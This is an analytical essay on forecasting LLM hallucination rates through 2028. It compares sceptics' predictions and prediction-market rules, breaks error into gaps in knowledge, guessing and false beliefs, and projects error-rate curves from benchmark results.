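Marcus (2025) argued in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that pure scaling had failed to produce artificial general intelligence. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten, apparently Marcus, said his main claim in 2022 was that more training data alone wouldn't solve hallucinations and reasoning, and added that this "still seems to be true".

Gary Marcus's claim about scaling holds up for hallucinations. The largest fall in hallucinations on AA-Omniscience, between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Carbon, came almost entirely from abstaining more often. But the claim is very hard to refute, because leading developers no longer rely on scaling alone. Models have become far better at reasoning since 2022, but reinforcement learning helped, so Marcus can say that this wasn't pure scaling either. One of his predictions for 2029, that pure language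 models will still hallucinate, stood at 67% in Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*. Taken literally, this prediction would come true if such a model invented a single fact.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told O'Brien in 2023 that the problem "isn't fixable". She also predicted that if developers tuned models to be right more often, the remaining failures would probably be in obscure cases where readers would have more trouble noticing them. This prediction has held up well in court filings and on HalluHard, where many of the remaining errors are harder to spot than invented references. Her view that correct answers are correct "by chance" has held up less well, because accuracy rises quite regularly with model size and with how often a fact appears in the training data.

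Some sceptical forecasts have been wrong. In about mid-2024 the blog AI Snake Oil wrote that building bigger models didn't look like a wise business decision, because high cost was holding back adoption more than limited ability was. Since then the largest open models have grown from 405 billion parameters to 1.6 trillion, and Jackson and colleagues report that Elon Musk said Grok 4 has 3 trillion. However, many of the largest models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word, which keeps down the cost the blog cited.

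### Forecasts that are still open

Manifold's *Before 2027, will OpenAI release a frontier model* has the clearest resolution rule. It resolves as yes if one of OpenAI's leading models, without internet access or a database, declines SimpleQA questions at least five times as often as it answers them wrongly. Traders put the chance at 59% in April 2026, but only a handful had taken part.

A ratio of at least five abstentions to one wrong answer means a conditional hallucination rate of at most 1/6, or 16.7%. GPT-5-thinking abstained once for every eight wrong answers, a rate of 89%, and the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini had a rate of 33%. GPT-6 Astra's rate on AA-Omniscience was 51%. Unless its rate on SimpleQA is much lower, or the newer GPT-6.2 Astra abstains far more, the answer at the end of December will be no. Gemini 4 Carbon's 11% on AA-Omniscience suggests that a Google model could already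 pass such a test.

The rule has the odd side effect that a accurate model can fail while a much less accurate one passes. A model that answered 97% of questions correctly and 1% incorrectly, and declined to answer 2%, would fail because its ratio of unanswered questions to wrong answers is only two to one. A model that was right on 10%, wrong on 15% and declined to answer 75% would pass, unless the question's author decided that the result was rigged.

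Manifold's *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028* has far more traders and a much vaguer rule. It stood at 40% in February 2026. Its creator first leaned towards resolving it as no if they could get a hallucination by copying any suitable prompt. They later suggested that a reputable report of a 95% reduction would be enough for a yes. If GPT-4 had been wrong on 60% of some set of questions, that reduction would leave 3%. In 2025 the creator clarified that the whole product counts, including web search.

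One trader proposed a similar limit of about 3% wrong on SimpleQA, with more than half of the questions attempted. But about 3% of SimpleQA's items are faulty, so a model that never made a mistake might not pass. With search, gpt-5-thinking already gets 95.1% right. Whether a product counts as "fixed" could depend on which version of the rule is used, so the 40% is partly a forecast of what the creator will decide.

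### Which histories to count

There is a decent case for extrapolating from older applications. Speech, image and face recognition improved through neural networks and growing datasets, as language models have. Hestness and colleagues found power laws in text prediction as well as in speech and images. Error rates that seemed stuck, such as the 15% on telephone speech, fell again when researchers changed their methods, so a forecast in the mid-2000s that they would never fall further would have been wrong. Some of the later plateaus came largely from faults in the tests.

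But the rates of improvement in these histories differ widely. The table converts each rate to an average yearly fall and applies it for two years to the 22% overall error rate of Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience.

| History | Average fall per year | 22% would become, by autumn 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Word tagging, 2011–2018 | 4% | 20% |
| Telephone speech, 1995–2021 | 8% | 18% |
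| Images, first guess, 2015–2022 | 13% | 17% |
| Mugshot searches with a strict threshold, 2021–2025 | 27% | 12% |
| Images, five guesses, 2010–2017 | 30% | 11% |
| Mugshot searches without a threshold, 2013–2018 | 46% | 6% |

The forecast depends as much on the years chosen as on the field. From 2022 to 2026 the published error rate for first guesses on ImageNet fell by less than 1% a year, and a decline that slow would leave the 22% almost unchanged. The strict mugshot searches are also hard to compare with language models, because that row measures missed matches at a fixed rate of false matches. The equivalent improvement for a language model would be to answer more questions correctly without giving more wrong answers.

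People also tend to remember the technologies that kept improving. AI Snake Oil gives two examples of trends that stopped. Processor clock speeds stopped rising in the 2000s, when manufacturers decided that further increases cost too much and achieved little. Aircraft stopped getting faster in the 1970s, mainly because buyers cared more about fuel. The earlier trend gave no sign in either case that it was about to end. Factual recall could also stop improving if web search becomes good enough that developers see no reason to pay for models that store more facts.

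The older tests also had fixed contents, whereas people can ask a language model anything. Improvement on a fixed set of recordings doesn't guarantee the same improvement on new questions.

People probably ask different questions as models improve. Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones, and one question in ten is hard. Its overall error rate is 2.9%. A successor halves both rates, so people trust it with more difficult work, and three questions in ten are now hard. The overall error rate rises to 3.35%, although the new model is more accurate on both easy and hard questions. Nobody can tell how large this effect is without a public record of how hard users' questions are from year to year.

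### Where the remaining errors come from

A forecast for language models has a better chance if it treats different sources of error separately. A simple version is

overall error rate = u × g + b

Here u is the share of questions to which the model doesn't have the answer, and g is the share of those that it answers anyway. b is the share of questions on which the model has a false belief, meaning it has stored a wrong answer as fact. The formula ignores lucky guesses.

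Scale lowers u, because larger models store more facts. It may also raise g, as it seems to have done in the Qwen3.5 family, where larger models abstained less often. The answering policy, which developers set mainly in post-training, lowers g and can do so even for facts missing from the training data. The statistical minimum for base models therefore doesn't apply to a finished product.

Neither scaling nor abstention easily lowers b. A widely repeated falsehood, or a tax rule that changed after training, looks like a well-supported fact in the training data. A larger model can therefore still learn it, and a model that abstains only when unsure will still state it. Developers need better sources, newer data or a search tool to remove these errors, although a larger model might be better at working out which of two conflicting sources to trust.

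Nobody has measured b on AA-Omniscience, but Carbon was wrong on 4.6% of questions, which is a rough upper limit on its false beliefs because the figure also includes any remaining guesses and faults in the answer key. The next table uses an assumed b of 3% for both Carbon and Fable 5.1, with the other values calculated from their published results.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
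| Right answers | 68% | 59% |
| Doesn't have the answer (u) | 29% | 38% |
| Answers anyway (g) | 66% | 4% |
| False beliefs (b, assumed) | 3% | 3% |
| Overall error rate | 22% | 4.6% |
| Error rate if u or g halves | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| Error rate if b halves | 20.5% | 3.1% |

False beliefs make up little of Fable 5.1's error so far. Under this assumption, they already make up most of Carbon's errors, so cleaner data would help Carbon more than further caution or scale. The split would shift if b were 1% or 4%, but a cautious model will always reach the limit set by false beliefs first.

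The formula also gives a rough estimate of the effect of scale alone. In the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy rose by about 10 points with each tenfold increase in size. If a version of Fable 5.1 ten times larger gained the same amount, u would fall from 29% to 19% and the overall error rate from 22% to about 15.5%. If g also rose to 75%, the error rate would be about 17%. Lowering g to Carbon's 4% without increasing the model's size would reduce the error rate to about 4%, but the model would also give fewer correct answers.

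### Two projections to 2028

The following projections are illustrative and start from the most accurate model at each date, because those models answer nearly everything and are less affected by changes in policy. When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, Grok 4 was the most accurate model, at 39%. Jackson and colleagues give it a conditional hallucination rate of 64%, so its overall error rate was also 39%. In autumn 2026, Fable 5.1 was wrong on 22% of questions. The interval was slightly under a year, but treating it as a full year keeps the arithmetic simple.

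The first projection assumes that the error rate keeps falling by 44% a year. The second assumes that the rate can't fall below 5%, and that the part above this floor, which fell from 34 points to 17, keeps halving each year. The floor is about Carbon's current rate, so it is a generous allowance for false beliefs and faults in the answer key.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
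| Steady proportional decline | 39% | 22% | 12.4% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Decline towards a 5% floor | 39% | 22% | 13.5% | 9.3% | 6.1% |

Both curves fit the data perfectly because there are only two data points. Other reasonable choices from the same year give very different results for 2028.

| Start and end of the measured year | Steady decline, 2028 | With a 5% floor, 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (39%) to Fable 5.1 (22%, new questions) | 7.0% | 9.3% |
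| Grok 4 (39%) to Fable 5.1 (24%, old questions) | 9.1% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 (49%) to Fable 5.1 (22%) | 4.4% | 7.5% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (31%) to Fable 5.1 (22%) | 11.1% | 12.3% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (31%) to Carbon (4.6%) | 0.1% | already below the floor |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the same accuracy at launch, so the choice between them is close to arbitrary, but it changes the first projection by almost 3 points. The change of questions in October 2026 affects the result nearly as much as the floor does. Fable 5.1 had an error rate of 24% on the old set and 22% on the new one, and that small difference raises the 2028 figure from 7.0% to 9.1%.

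The last row follows the models with the best net score. Projecting it forward treats a change of policy as a trend, since Carbon's caution was mostly a one-time gain. An error rate of 0.1% would mean three wrong answers in 3,000, while faults in 3% of the answer key could produce about 90 apparent errors. Projecting from a shorter period can also give an error rate that rises every year. This would happen with a projection starting in August 2026, because the error rate of the most accurate model rose from 22% to 24% in September, when Fable 5.1 replaced Fable 5.

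Results from 2027 are unlikely to show which curve is closer, because the two differ by about 1 point that year, roughly the margin of error for a single run of 3,000 questions. The 2.3-point gap in 2028 would be detectable if the questions and the grader stayed the same. An error rate of 7% or less would favour the steady decline, provided the model still attempted more than 90% of the questions. Without that condition, a developer could reach 7% at any time by making a model abstain more often. If several models in a row met the condition but stayed at 9% or 10% while developers kept enlarging them, a floor would be more likely.

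Wrong answers could provide evidence sooner. A wrong answer is probably a guess if it changes when the question is reworded, or if the model abstains when the prompt states a heavy penalty for errors. Scale or policy can still remove guesses. If models from several companies give the same wrong answer every time, they have probably learned the same false claim or the answer key is wrong, and checking the source can show which. A rising share of shared false claims among the remaining errors would be the best early sign of a floor on the error rate.
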